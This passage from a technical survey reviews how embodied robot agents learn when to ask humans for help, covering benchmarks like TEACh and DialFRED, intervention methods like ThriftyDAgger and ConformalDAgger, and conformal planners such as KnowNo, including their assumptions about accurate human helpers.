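A Commander can give a wrong or confusing answer, but Padmakumar and colleagues kept only successful sessions for their benchmarks, about three-quarters of the 4,365 they collected. Some sessions failed because of problems with the simulator, such as objects that were difficult to put down. Others failed because the connection dropped or a partner stopped responding. The benchmarks therefore include human mistakes that the pair overcame, but an agent that learns only from them has no examples of what to do when a helper stops responding.

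In most of the TEACh benchmarks, the agent reads recorded messages, as in Vision-and-Dialog Navigation. One instead requires programs for both roles, the Commander and the Follower. Padmakumar and colleagues spent about 150 hours writing rules for the two. Their Commander reads the next subgoal from the simulator and sends a list of actions, with screen coordinates for the objects to use, and their Follower carries out each action in turn. The pair completed 24.4 percent of tasks overall but failed every attempt at four of the twelve chores, including making breakfast, because the rules didn't cover them.

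The form of the help also matters. According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a trained Follower completed almost no tasks when its Commander passed on the simulator's text for the next subgoal. That text was true and relevant, but the Follower couldn't turn it into the right actions.

### Answers from the simulator's records

*DialFRED* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022) lets household agents ask a program where an object is, what it looks like, or which way to turn. The paper describes the program as a "crude" simulation of a user.

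For the first type, the program calculates the object's direction from the agent and looks up what the object is on or in. For appearance, it takes the material from the simulator's records and the colour from the object's pixels. For directions, it compares the agent's starting position with the end point of an expert demonstration of the task, which reveals part of the solution. It then fills in a template. In one example, the agent asks where the fork is, and the program replies, "The fork is behind you on the countertop." A person answering the same question wrote, "It is on the kitchen island behind you." Both are correct, but the second is useful only to an agent that can identify a kitchen island. The program should almost never be wrong, though it could misname a colour when converting pixel values into words.

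Gao and colleagues also collected 53,000 questions and answers from crowdworkers. Each worker watched a ten-second clip of the scene, chose a question that might help with the task, watched the expert's solution, and then answered their own question. The answers are in natural language, but each worker already knew what the question meant, so the data contain no misunderstandings between two people.

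The researchers gave each task to two workers, who seldom chose the same question. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.13, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. DialFRED's agent first learned to imitate the workers' choices, then improved through trial and error, with the program answering its questions. Later agents, including the language-model agent in *HELPER-X* (2024), have used the same program. Philipov, Dongre and colleagues object in *Simulating User Agents for Embodied Conversational-AI* (2024) that the program's fixed replies may miss the complexity and variety of real interactions.

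### An agent that answers its own questions

*ELBA* (Shen, Bis and colleagues, 2023) largely does without a helper. Its agent works on TEACh tasks and considers asking a question when its confusion passes a threshold. One measure of confusion is entropy, as in VNLA. The agent then prepares several pairs of questions and answers. Some use templates like DialFRED's, filled in with facts from the simulator. For the rest, the agent's own planner predicts the next action, such as "pickup potato", which serves as the answer, and a language model writes a question to match. A third model picks a pair that suits the situation, and the agent "asks" the question only if the answer reduces its confusion.

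The agent thus sees the answer before it decides whether to ask, which is impossible with a person. The answers can also be wrong, because the agent's own models produce many of them. Checking whether an answer reduces the agent's confusion doesn't solve this problem, since a wrong answer can also make the agent more confident. In one failed run, the agent's answer described a white table as black, and the agent headed for a black object instead.

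The questions raised the success rate in unseen rooms from 4.9 to 5.7 percent. In a test with template answers only, the agent asked an average of 44 questions per task. An agent that asked every three steps did slightly better but needed 102 questions. Shen and colleagues could allow so many questions because a simulated helper answered them, whereas few people would answer 44 questions about a single chore.

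### Whether agents should ask the questions people ask

The Recursive Mental Model and DialFRED both start by copying human questions. In their 2021 framework for requesting information, Nguyen and colleagues argue that this can teach an agent to ask the wrong questions, because people ask about things they don't know and an agent may lack different knowledge. For example, people rarely ask what is next to them because they recognize objects easily, but a robot with poor vision in an unfamiliar building may need that information.

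The recorded conversations give this argument some support. In the sample that Thomason and colleagues annotated, 22.7 percent of the navigators' messages had no real content, such as "Ok, now where?" These messages were enough for a helper who could see the navigator's view and the correct route, but an agent that copied them would learn little about which information it was missing.

Nguyen and colleagues instead let the agent learn by trial and error when to ask about its location, the goal or a subgoal about halfway along the shortest path. The penalty is 0.01 for each request or move, plus 1 for each step left to the goal when the agent stops. A request is therefore worthwhile if it brings the agent even a hundredth of a step closer on average, so the helper's time counts for very little.

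The most useful type of information depended on the situation. When the agent started from a new room in a familiar building, a description of its location at every step raised its success rate from 43.4 to 77.9 percent. In unseen buildings, these location descriptions raised it only from 3.0 to 4.1 percent, while a single description of the goal raised it to 9.7 percent. The trained agent, which could also ask for subgoals, reached 19.8 percent. It asked about the goal at the start and usually asked for subgoals in the middle of a run, after it had failed to reach the goal alone. An agent that made about as many requests of each type, but at less carefully chosen times, reached 12.7 percent.

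As in HANNA, the agent lost most of the benefit of the help when trying to follow it. A version that always reached its subgoals had a success rate of 92.6 percent in unseen buildings.

These results show that an agent can learn which information it needs without copying people, but not that copying would be worse, because none of the agents compared learned from human questions. The framework also makes the answers easy for the agent to use and hard for a person to give. A full description of a location names the room and up to 20 objects within five metres, with the distance and direction of each, and the agent receives it as data instead of sentences.

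## Experts who take over the controls

In a direct intervention, an expert takes the controls, so the robot cannot misread the help. Someone must still decide when the expert takes over and when the robot gets control back. The expert's mistakes also matter more, because the robot carries them out immediately.

### A separate policy that calls the expert

In *Ask4Help*, Singh, Weihs and colleagues (2022) let a household agent call an expert without retraining the agent. They train a small second policy that reads the agent's internal memory at every step and chooses whether the agent or the expert acts next. In the main task, the agent must find an object, such as an apple, in a simulated home and stop within a metre of it. The expert is an oracle helper, a program that computes the shortest path to the object.

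The asking policy learns by trial and error. It loses 10 points if the run fails, 1 point the first time it calls the expert in a run, and 0.01 points for each step the expert takes. The penalty per step is small because Singh and colleagues assume that a person who has already stopped to help loses little by helping for a moment longer. In a run with 17 expert steps, the average in one test, the policy loses 1.17 points for using the expert, so calling the expert improves the expected score only if it raises the chance of success by at least about 12 percentage points. The researchers also varied the penalty for failure from 1 to 30 during training and gave its value to the policy as an input, so a user can change how often the robot asks without retraining.

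In a second task, the agent must put the objects in a room back where they were. The table gives results for both tasks in unseen environments.

| Task | When the expert acts | Expert's share of steps (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an object | Never | 0 | 52 |
| Finding an object | When the learned policy calls | 13 | 86 |
| Rearranging a room | Never | 0 | 6.9 |
| Rearranging a room | At random steps | 40 | 77.5 |
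| Rearranging a room | When the agent's two most probable actions are nearly tied | 63 | 89.9 |
| Rearranging a room | When the learned policy calls | 39 | 90.4 |
| Rearranging a room | Always | 100 | 92.8 |

As in VNLA, most of the benefit comes from having the helper at all. In the rearrangement task, an expert who takes over at random steps raises the success rate by about 71 points, and learning when to ask adds another 13.

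The share of steps the expert takes understates how much the expert helps. In the object search, the agent took about 157 steps per run and the expert took 17. When Singh and colleagues replaced the trained agent with one that moves at random, the policy gave the expert 99 percent of the steps. That came to only 27 steps per run, though just 76 percent of those runs succeeded. So an expert that does almost the whole job takes about ten more steps than one that assists a trained agent. The share is low largely because the trained agent searches for a long time before it calls the expert.

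### People and faulty programs as the expert

Singh and colleagues point out that anyone who had a program that knew the way to every object could use it instead of the agent. They therefore tried other experts in 131 runs, without retraining the asking policy. Eleven members of their research institute took over using a keyboard. Several faulty programs also served as experts, each replacing a fixed share of the correct actions with random ones.

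| Expert | Expert's share of steps (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 55.7 |
| Shortest-path program | 11.1 | 87.7 |
| People | 12.3 | 81.6 |
| Program with 20% random actions | 11.8 | 84.0 |
| Program with 40% random actions | 12.0 | 80.2 |
| Program with 80% random actions | 19.9 | 61.8 |

People did almost as well as the shortest-path program. Many of their failures came from misjudging the scoring rule and ending the run when the object was in sight but more than a metre away. They had some advantages over an ordinary helper, though, because the interface showed them the home from above and they had agreed to sit at the keyboard and wait for requests.

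The results for the faulty programs are less reassuring than they look, because the programs make mistakes at random, as in *Just Ask*. A person who wrongly believes that the apple is in the bedroom may steer the wrong way for twenty steps in a row, which none of the faulty programs does.

The frozen agent also learns nothing from being helped. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it may call the expert repeatedly in the same situation, which would frustrate a person.

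### Asking within a budget

Takeovers can also teach the robot. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an expert supplies correct actions for the situations the robot gets into, and the robot retrains on the growing collection. In HG-DAgger, a less demanding variant, the person decides when to take over but must watch the robot constantly. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the robot decide when the person takes over, within a budget that the supervisor sets.

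The robot hands over control in two kinds of situation:

- **It has little experience of the situation.** The robot trains several copies of its policy on different samples of the supervisor's actions. If the copies propose very different actions, the situation is probably novel.
- **It is likely to fail.** A separate network estimates the chance of completing the task, giving less weight to success that is further off. Risk is 1 minus this estimate. Lowering a ring over a peg, for example, can be familiar and still difficult.

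If the supervisor sets a budget of 1 percent, the robot chooses each threshold so that 1 percent of the states it has visited are above that threshold. Either threshold can trigger a request, so the total can approach 2 percent. In the main test, novelty triggered a switch in 1.15 percent of steps and risk in 0.79 percent.

The robot gets control back only when its proposed action is close to the supervisor's and the risk is below the median for the states it has visited. This stricter rule prevents control from switching back and forth. It also treats the supervisor's action as correct, so a supervisor who steers badly stays in control as long as the robot's proposed action is too different, even if the robot would do better.

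Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of takeovers in a run, L is the time lost by switching, and I is the number of actions per takeover. A few long takeovers are therefore better than many short ones if switching is slow.

### One supervisor, then ten with three robots each

In the main test, a person at a keyboard supervises a simulated robot arm that must pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Hoque and colleagues then had ten participants supervise three simulated arms at once. The table compares the two experiments. With SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, two earlier methods, the robot asks for help when it predicts that its action would differ from the supervisor's.

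| Method | One arm: takeovers per training run | One arm: supervisor's actions per training run | One arm: success alone after training (%) | Three arms: tasks completed | Three arms: card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 | 5.1 | Did not play |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

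With one arm, ThriftyDAgger trains the best-performing robot but needs more than three times as many supervisor actions as LazyDAgger. Putting the averages into the formula gives a burden of 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger and 1.46L + 13.2 for LazyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger therefore burdens the supervisor less only if each switch takes more than about 52 time steps, and a run lasts at most 175.

Unlike an oracle, the ten participants were also playing a card-matching game, which they paused whenever a robot asked for help. With ThriftyDAgger, they found 58 percent more pairs than with the next best method, and the robots completed 80 percent more tasks. Robots sometimes had to wait, for an average of 26 time steps with ThriftyDAgger and 37 or 38 with the other two methods that let the robot ask. With HG-DAgger, the participants had to watch all three arms and could not play.

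The study measures how much interruptions burden people, but it can't show what happens when they ignore a request, because they were told to stop and help. It also doesn't measure the quality of their corrections. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that adding corrections to the training data helps only if they are accurate and cover the relevant failures.

Hoque and colleagues also trained a physical surgical robot to route a cable around four pegs. The robot succeeded without help in 12 of 15 attempts with their method and 10 of 15 with HG-DAgger, a difference too small to show that either method is better.

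### When the expert changes strategy

DAgger assumes that the expert's strategy stays the same. Suppose a person has taught a robot to wipe a board in a straight line and now prefers a zigzag. Copies of the robot's policy may still agree on the straight line, because they all learned from the same demonstrations and the board looks the same as before. A robot that relies on disagreement between the copies to decide when to ask for help can therefore miss the change.

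*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) presents ConformalDAgger, a method that uses the expert's feedback to adjust the trigger for asking for help while the robot works. The method puts an interval around each action the robot proposes. It uses conformal prediction to size these intervals so that they contain the right answer, taken to be the expert's action, a chosen share of the time. A wide interval means that the robot has recently predicted the expert's actions badly, and the robot asks for help when the interval's size passes a threshold.

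Feedback doesn't arrive at every step, so the method changes the interval's margin, q, only when it does:

q(next) = q + (γ / p) × (err − α) × obs

- **obs** is 1 if the expert gives an action at this step and 0 otherwise.
- **err** is 1 if the expert's action falls outside the interval and 0 if it falls inside.
- **α** is the target miss rate, such as 0.1. It has nothing to do with the response rate that Rosenthal and colleagues call α.
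- **γ** sets how fast the margin changes.
- **p** is the probability of receiving feedback at this step.

With α = 0.1, γ = 1 centimetre and p = 0.2, the margin grows by (1 / 0.2) × 0.9 = 4.5 centimetres if the expert's action falls outside the interval. If the action falls inside, the margin shrinks by half a centimetre, so it takes nine actions inside the interval to offset one outside. Without feedback, the margin stays the same. Dividing by p makes up for the steps without feedback. With feedback at one step in five, each change is five times as large, so the average change per step is the same as with constant feedback.

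Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the actual miss rate and α. If γ and p are constant, the bound over T steps simplifies to

B / (γT) + 1 / (pT)

where B is the largest possible prediction error. If B is 10 centimetres in the example above, the bound is 0.15 after 100 steps, so the miss rate could be as high as 25 percent instead of 10. After 1,000 steps, the bound is 0.015. The researchers acknowledge that real deployments are finite. The proof also averages over which pieces of feedback happen to arrive, so the bound can't hold in every individual run. If none arrives, the margin never moves and every interval could miss.

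The method only partly relaxes the assumption of constant feedback. The expert may or may not step in unasked, but Zhao and colleagues assume that a person answers every request from the robot. The method also requires a known value of p, which the researchers set themselves in their experiments.

### A simulated cup and a real whiteboard

In simulation, the robot moves a cup to the place the expert prefers. The expert is a program that always moves straight towards its current goal and provides an action without being asked in 20 percent of steps. In one version, the goal changes at the sixth session (session 5, counting from zero). ConformalDAgger responds within that session, and the share of steps with expert feedback rises from about 20 to 60 percent. With EnsembleDAgger, which relies partly on disagreement between copies of the policy, the share stays near 30 percent.

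After the expert's goal changes, ConformalDAgger's intervals miss the expert's action at most 40 percent of the time, while EnsembleDAgger's miss it every time at first. The miss rates later settle at about 20 percent for ConformalDAgger and 40 percent for EnsembleDAgger. In the cup task, the two methods perform similarly when the expert's goal stays the same or only the robot's starting position changes. In another simulated task, threading a ring over a peg, the expert stays the same, but the robot trained with ConformalDAgger still succeeds alone more often than those trained with the other methods. Its initial policy is poor, so ConformalDAgger has it ask for more help.

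For the physical test, a person used a virtual-reality controller to give a robot arm 50 demonstrations of wiping a marker line off a whiteboard in a straight path. The robot then did the task 25 times with an expert's help before retraining. The expert kept wiping in a straight line in one condition and switched to a zigzag in the other. Each takeover lasted 16 time steps, or about a second.

When the expert kept the original strategy, the interval varied a little because the person's movements were noisy, but it never became wide enough to trigger a request in the session that Zhao and colleagues analysed. When the expert used a new strategy, the interval passed the threshold about halfway through the session. The robot's own requests brought up to about 35 time steps of help. After retraining, the robot wiped in a clearer zigzag than robots trained with SafeDAgger or EnsembleDAgger. LazyDAgger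 followed a similar pattern when it requested help, but it didn't do so in every session and therefore collected too little data on the new strategy.

The person in this test was present throughout, and so was more dependable than the word "intermittent" suggests. To simulate unsolicited help, the interface requested a takeover with 20 percent probability at any point, so even this help was a response to a program.

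### A new strategy may be a worse one

The experiments support the claim that ConformalDAgger detects when an expert has changed, but they don't test whether the robot should follow the change. The err term records only that the expert did something the robot didn't predict. A better technique, fatigue, or a misunderstanding about which line to wipe can all produce the same signal. In each case, the robot asks for more help and learns to copy what the expert does.

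The coverage guarantee has the same limit. An interval that contains the expert's action 90 percent of the time contains a good action that often only if the expert is right. In the whiteboard test, Zhao and colleagues describe the zigzag as a refinement, but they judge the retrained robots by how closely the robots follow it and don't report whether it cleans the board better. If the expert had switched to a pattern that left half the line on the board, the method would have treated it the same way.

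A bad change could also replace good behavior the robot has already learned. In the whiteboard test, the robot keeps only its 6,000 most recent training examples, so new actions gradually displace old ones. To tell an improvement from a mistake, the robot would need evidence that doesn't come from the expert's actions, such as a camera check of how much ink remains.

### Takeovers by people who make mistakes

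Recent studies suggest that this is a practical problem. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and to place a waypoint when they thought it needed help. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to recover. Only five participants were experienced, so the comparison with them is less certain. If operators differ this much, a robot could misinterpret a shift change as a change in the operator's strategy.

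*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) examined the quality of takeovers. Eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. The researchers scored each action with a program they had trained to do the same tasks and estimate the distance to success. After a takeover action, the goal was on average 3.16 times as many steps away as after the program's best action, compared with 1.91 times for actions in people's full demonstrations. In 30.1 percent of takeovers, the arm ended up farther from the goal than when the person took over.

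These figures probably make people look somewhat worse than they were. The scoring program has its own way of doing each task, so someone who backs up to grasp an object from the other side may appear to be undoing progress. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people and trained robots often preferred different solutions. Even so, the study contradicts the assumption that a person who takes over will supply the best action.

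Some methods store takeovers as if they were correct. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025), for example, records each one as an additional demonstration. Others limit how much the robot relies on the operator:

- **Trust consistent actions more.** Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, keep the robot close to the operator's actions in situations where those actions are consistent, and let it depart from them where they vary. Their robot reached 90 percent success in at most half the time that a leading earlier method needed. An operator who makes the same mistake every time would still earn its trust.
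- **Learn from the moment of takeover.** A method called RLIF penalizes what the robot was doing when the person stepped in. As *UniIntervene++* (2026) explains, this removes the need for the correction itself to be nearly optimal.
- **Treat the takeover as a hint.** Teegavarapu and colleagues give the robot a small bonus for the operator's actions, which encourages it to explore nearby, while task success remains the main reward. On a two-armed task of putting a bottle into a backpack pocket, their robot succeeded in 50 percent of attempts. A robot trained without the bonus, in a separate run with its own takeovers, never completed the task.

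*ROVE* (2026) trains humanoid robots and treats takeovers as mixed in quality. It cites evidence that a mismatch between the operator's and the robot's hand positions at the handover can make the robot jump abruptly and perform worse afterwards.

These findings also affect experiments in which a program plays the operator. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared six learning methods under four real operators and three simulated ones. One simulated operator took over at random and another whenever the robot's current action was poor. A third took over when the robot had stopped making progress, which is what the real operators tended to do. The ranking of the methods depended on the operator. For example, HG-DAgger benefited from the operator that reacted to poor actions, while a different method did better with random takeovers.

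Only the progress-based operator ranked all six methods in the same order as the real people. But it predicted individual takeovers poorly. A person had taken over in 17.5 percent of the cases where it predicted a takeover, compared with 8.4 percent for random guesses.

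## How conformal prediction decides when a robot asks

ConformalDAgger uses conformal prediction to put an interval around a robot's next movement. KnowNo, a planner introduced by Ren and colleagues, applies it to written plans. A language model proposes several next steps, conformal prediction removes the unlikely ones, and the robot asks a person if more than one is left. The user sets a target success rate, and the method works out how readily the robot must ask to reach it. The method guarantees that rate only if the person always answers correctly.

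### How KnowNo gives each option a probability

KnowNo first gives a language model a text prompt that lists the objects in view, the person's instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes. The model writes four possible next steps that differ in meaning, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave. A program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and puts all five in random order, labelled A to E. The fifth option ensures that the list always contains a correct answer, even when the model's four are all wrong.

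KnowNo then uses a second prompt to have the model answer with the single letter of the correct option, and reads the probability that the model assigns to each of the five letters. With the two bowls, the probabilities might be 0.48 for the plastic bowl, 0.35 for the metal bowl and 0.17 for the other three options combined.

Scoring letters instead of whole sentences keeps an option's length from affecting its score. A model computes the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, so a long sentence tends to score lower than an equally sensible short one. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences, the robot asked more often. The effect was greatest in simulated tasks with vague quantities, such as "a few blocks", where the options varied most in length. In those tasks, the robot asked in every trial, compared with 79 percent of trials when it used letters.

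### How the calibration set fixes the threshold

Because language models can be confidently wrong, KnowNo checks these probabilities against a calibration set, a collection of scenes like those the robot will face, in which someone has marked the correct option. Each calibration example gets a *nonconformity score*:

s = 1 − f

Here f is the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means that the model did badly. KnowNo sorts the N scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

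⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where ε (epsilon) is the failure rate the user accepts and the brackets mean "round up". This score is called q, and in statistical terms it is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ / N quantile of the scores. In a new scene, the prediction set contains every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose that in nine calibration scenes, the model assigned probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10 to the correct option. The scores are then 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. For a success rate of 80 percent, ε is 0.2 and the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score is 0.70, so the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30. For a success rate of 90 percent, the robot uses the ninth score, 0.90, and the threshold falls to 0.10. The table applies both thresholds to two new scenes.

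| Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | Other three options, in total | Target of 80% (keeps 0.30 and above) | Target of 90% (keeps 0.10 and above) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.17 | Asks | Asks |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Heats the plastic bowl | Asks |

A target of 95 percent would require a tenth score, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep all five options every time. That target needs at least 19 calibration examples.

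The resulting *coverage* guarantee is

P(the prediction set contains the correct option) ≥ 1 − ε

If the new scene comes from the same source as the nine calibration scenes, its score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth among all ten, so the chance that it is no higher than the eighth-lowest calibration score is at least 8 in 10. This guarantee no longer holds if the robot moves from the office kitchen where it was calibrated to a workshop, because the ranks are then not equally likely.

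This argument does not require a good model. A poor one gives correct options low probabilities, which lowers the threshold, enlarges the prediction sets and makes the robot ask more. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced their usual model, Google's PaLM 2, with an early version of GPT-3.5 that was biased towards the letters D and E. The share of correct plans on kitchen tasks stayed at 87 percent, but the help rate rose from 67 to 86 percent. A robot that always keeps all five options has perfect coverage, but the person makes every decision. Judging a robot therefore requires both its coverage and its help rate.

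The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. An unlucky set with too many easy scenes would set the threshold too high, and the robot would ask too rarely in every later task. Ren and colleagues add a safety margin so that they don't need to collect a new set for each task. They use 400 examples and choose the margin so that 99 percent of such sets would give at least the promised coverage. To promise 85 percent coverage, they must calibrate for about 89 percent.

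### The person in the proof

Ren and colleagues' single-step guarantee connects coverage, which describes a list of options, to task completion, which is what the user wants. It applies to tasks that the robot plans only once. With 99 percent probability over the choice of calibration set, the robot completes at least a fraction 1 − ε of new tasks. The proof works "under the assumption of accurate human help". If the person never errs, a task can fail only because the correct option is missing from the set, and coverage limits how often that happens.

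The assumed person is an oracle helper who reads the remaining options and picks the correct one if it is there. If it isn't, the person halts the robot. If the correct choice is "an option not listed here", the person says what the robot should do instead. A real person might pick a wrong option from a set that contains the right one, and the task would then fail even though coverage held.

When several options are acceptable, the person must pick the one the model ranked highest, even if they would rather have another. Someone who asks for a soda and would take either a Coke or a Sprite must choose whichever the model ranked higher. KnowNo calibrates on the acceptable option with the highest probability, and in a task with several steps its guarantee depends on the person making that choice at each step. Ren and colleagues show the options in ranked order and ask the person to choose the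 first acceptable one.

They also prove that KnowNo keeps the prediction sets as small as possible on average if the model's probabilities are accurate. This doesn't guarantee that the robot asks as few questions as possible. For example, two sets of two options have the same average size as a set of one and a set of three, but the first pair leads to two questions and the second to only one. They leave minimizing the number of questions to future work.

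### Why the lowest score counts in a longer plan

If a robot has 85 percent coverage at each of three steps and its errors are independent, it would keep the correct option at all three only 61 percent of the time (0.85³). The errors usually aren't independent, because what the robot sees at the second step depends on what it did at the first. This dependence also invalidates the argument about ranks, which holds only if calibration and test examples are drawn separately from the same source.

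Ren and colleagues solve both problems by treating each whole task as one example. Someone marks the correct option at every step of each calibration task, and the task's score is 1 minus the lowest probability the model gave any of these options. The rest of the calculation is unchanged.

The lowest probability is the right one to use because the plan fails if even one correct option is missing. If the model gives the correct options at three steps probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.35, a threshold of 0.30 keeps all three, but a threshold of 0.40 excludes the third and the task fails. The average, 0.62, would hide the low probability at the third step.

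Scoring a task by its lowest probability also lets the robot work one step at a time. The lowest probability passes the threshold exactly when every probability does, so the robot can check each step against the same threshold as it arrives. The multi-step guarantee has the same form as the single-step one but applies to whole tasks. The calibration tasks contain only correct earlier actions, so they don't cover what follows a mistake, but a task with a mistake already counts as a failure.

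The drawback is that one threshold must be low enough for the hardest step of most tasks. The lowest probability in a task tends to be lower when the task is longer, so the threshold drops and the robot asks more questions at steps that would have been easy to get right.

### Tests in simulation and with physical robots

Each experiment used 400 calibration examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks. In the simulated test, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls on a table. Each instruction was unclear in one of three ways, and Ren and colleagues ran 200 trials for each method and type of instruction.

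KnowNo came closer overall to the 85 percent target than any of the alternatives. It asked for help in 18 percent of trials when the instruction used an unusual name, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, in 69 percent when the direction was vague, and in 79 percent when the quantity was vague.

The most informative comparison is between KnowNo and Simple Set, which uses the same probabilities without calibration. Simple Set starts with the most probable option and keeps adding others until their total probability passes a chosen level. At some success levels, KnowNo reduced the help rate by as much as 24 percent compared with Simple Set.

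In the first physical test, an arm sorted three toy foods, putting those a person likes on a blue plate and those the person dislikes on a green one. The prompt included the person's preferences for only ten of the 28 toys, so the robot had to guess or ask about the rest. In the second, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched objects, put them in drawers or threw them away. The targets were 75 and 85 percent. To compare help rates fairly, Ren and colleagues tuned Simple Set to produce the same share of correct plans as KnowNo.

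| Task | Method | Correct plans (%) | Completed tasks (%) | Average options kept | Help rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 50 trials | KnowNo | 76 | 74 | 1.72 | 58 of steps, 92 of trials |
| Sorting food, 50 trials | Simple Set | 76 | 72 | 2.04 | 72 of steps, 100 of trials |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41 | 38 | – | 0 |
| Mobile robot in a kitchen | KnowNo | 87 | 76 | 2.22 | 67 |
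| Mobile robot in a kitchen | Simple Set | 87 | 75 | 2.38 | 81 |
| Mobile robot in a kitchen | Never asks | 62 | 51 | – | 0 |

In both tasks, KnowNo met its target for correct plans and asked for help less often than Simple Set, though it still asked often. In the sorting task, the robot needed a person's help in 92 percent of trials and still failed about a quarter of them, which was the failure rate the user had agreed to. On the mobile robot, help raised the share of correct plans by 25 percentage points, and the robot asked a question in two-thirds of the tasks.

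In the kitchen, the robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly because its movements succeeded only about 86 percent of the time. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out any correct plan and that the text prompt describes the scene correctly. Ren and colleagues call this the primary limitation of their work.

### Who answered the robot's questions

In the sorting task, Ren and colleagues used a list in place of a person, assigning each of the 28 toys to a plate in advance. They write that they "simulate a human" who strongly prefers healthy food. In the simulated test, a program picked the goal and then replaced part of it with a vaguer word, so the correct answer was set before the robot received the instruction. The researchers don't report who answered the mobile robot. They state that they assume the human helps faithfully in all the experiments.

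A fixed list can represent a person's taste in food, but it doesn't simulate the person's conversation with the robot. The robot can turn a prediction set into an ordinary question, such as "Do you like peanut butter or not?" In the kitchen, a language model writes that question and could phrase it badly or drop an option. The proof doesn't cover this step because it assumes the person chooses directly from the prediction set.

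The researchers acknowledge the assumption in their discussion of limitations. They write that, for the guarantee to hold, "the human needs to faithfully provide help when the robot needs ...". They suggest that future work could add a model of human error to the conformal method.

An example from Ren and colleagues shows another weakness, unrelated to the helper. The instruction was to put the soda in the drawer, and the kitchen had a top drawer and a middle drawer. KnowNo kept only an option with the top drawer and didn't ask. The trial counted as a success because the person happened to mean the top drawer. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the language model's bias towards top drawers. If the person had meant the middle one, the robot would have made a mistake without asking, and the guarantee allows a certain share of such mistakes.

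### Asking too much and acting too soon

Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, measured how often this kind of error occurs. They argue that success rates and help rates can hide bad decisions, since a robot can ask the right number of questions about the wrong tasks. They therefore define two further measures:

- **Over-ask rate:** the share of unambiguous tasks in which the robot asks.
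- **Overstep rate:** the share of the robot's confident decisions that are wrong.

The researchers also count how often the prediction set exactly matches the options that fit the instruction. If someone asks for a soda and the robot offers a Coke, a Sprite and an apple, it is right to ask, but the apple should not be among the options.

Their own planner adds a reasoning step. Before the robot starts work, a language model is given 400 example tasks in which people have marked the valid options, and it writes an explanation of why those options are valid. When a new task arrives, the planner retrieves the three most similar examples, and the model reasons about the new task in the same way before it chooses. The model can then list the valid options directly, or the planner can apply KnowNo's conformal calculation to the model's probabilities.

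The table shows results with GPT-4 on 200 kitchen tasks, some of which involved safety. The conformal methods had a target of 85 percent.

| Planner | Success (%) | Help rate (%) | Over-ask rate (%) | Overstep rate (%) | Exactly the right options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 35.3 | 37.5 |
| Introspective, conformal | 87.5 | 63.0 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 58.0 |
| Introspective, direct | 96.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 93.0 |

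KnowNo nearly meets its target, but it asks in half of the tasks that need no question, and more than a third of its confident decisions are wrong. The guarantee permits this because it limits only the failure rate across all tasks. A robot that acts without asking in 22.5 percent of tasks and may fail in 15 percent of all tasks could, in principle, be wrong in two-thirds of the cases where it doesn't ask. Those cases matter most to someone living with the robot, because no one gets a chance to stop it.

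The reasoning step reduces both kinds of error, but calibration then makes the results worse. The direct version does better than the conformal one on every measure of error in the table, but it has no guarantee and no setting the user can adjust to balance success against the number of questions. Liang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and say future work should narrow the gap.

"Success" in this comparison means that the prediction set contains what the user wanted. Nobody answers the questions, and the scoring assumes an oracle helper who would always choose the right option. The score also doesn't reflect how dangerous the other options are. In a separate test with only safety-critical tasks, 64 percent of KnowNo's prediction sets included a potentially unsafe option, compared with 6 percent for direct introspective planning. A distracted person might choose the metal bowl from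 such a list, which an oracle would never do.

### An independent test with larger kitchens

KnowNo's test scenes have only three or four objects each. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder set of 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, described entirely in text, with an average of about 23 objects per scene. Each pair contains a clear instruction and an ambiguous version of it. For example, "pour it into a ceramic mug" becomes "pour it into a mug" in a kitchen that also has a glass mug.

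The ambiguous versions fall into three groups. In the first, which makes up 42 percent of them, the answer depends on the user's preference, as with the mugs, so the robot should ask. In the other two, the robot should use common sense or knowledge of safety to decide without asking. For example, a robot that has to crack two eggs should take chicken eggs rather than goose eggs.

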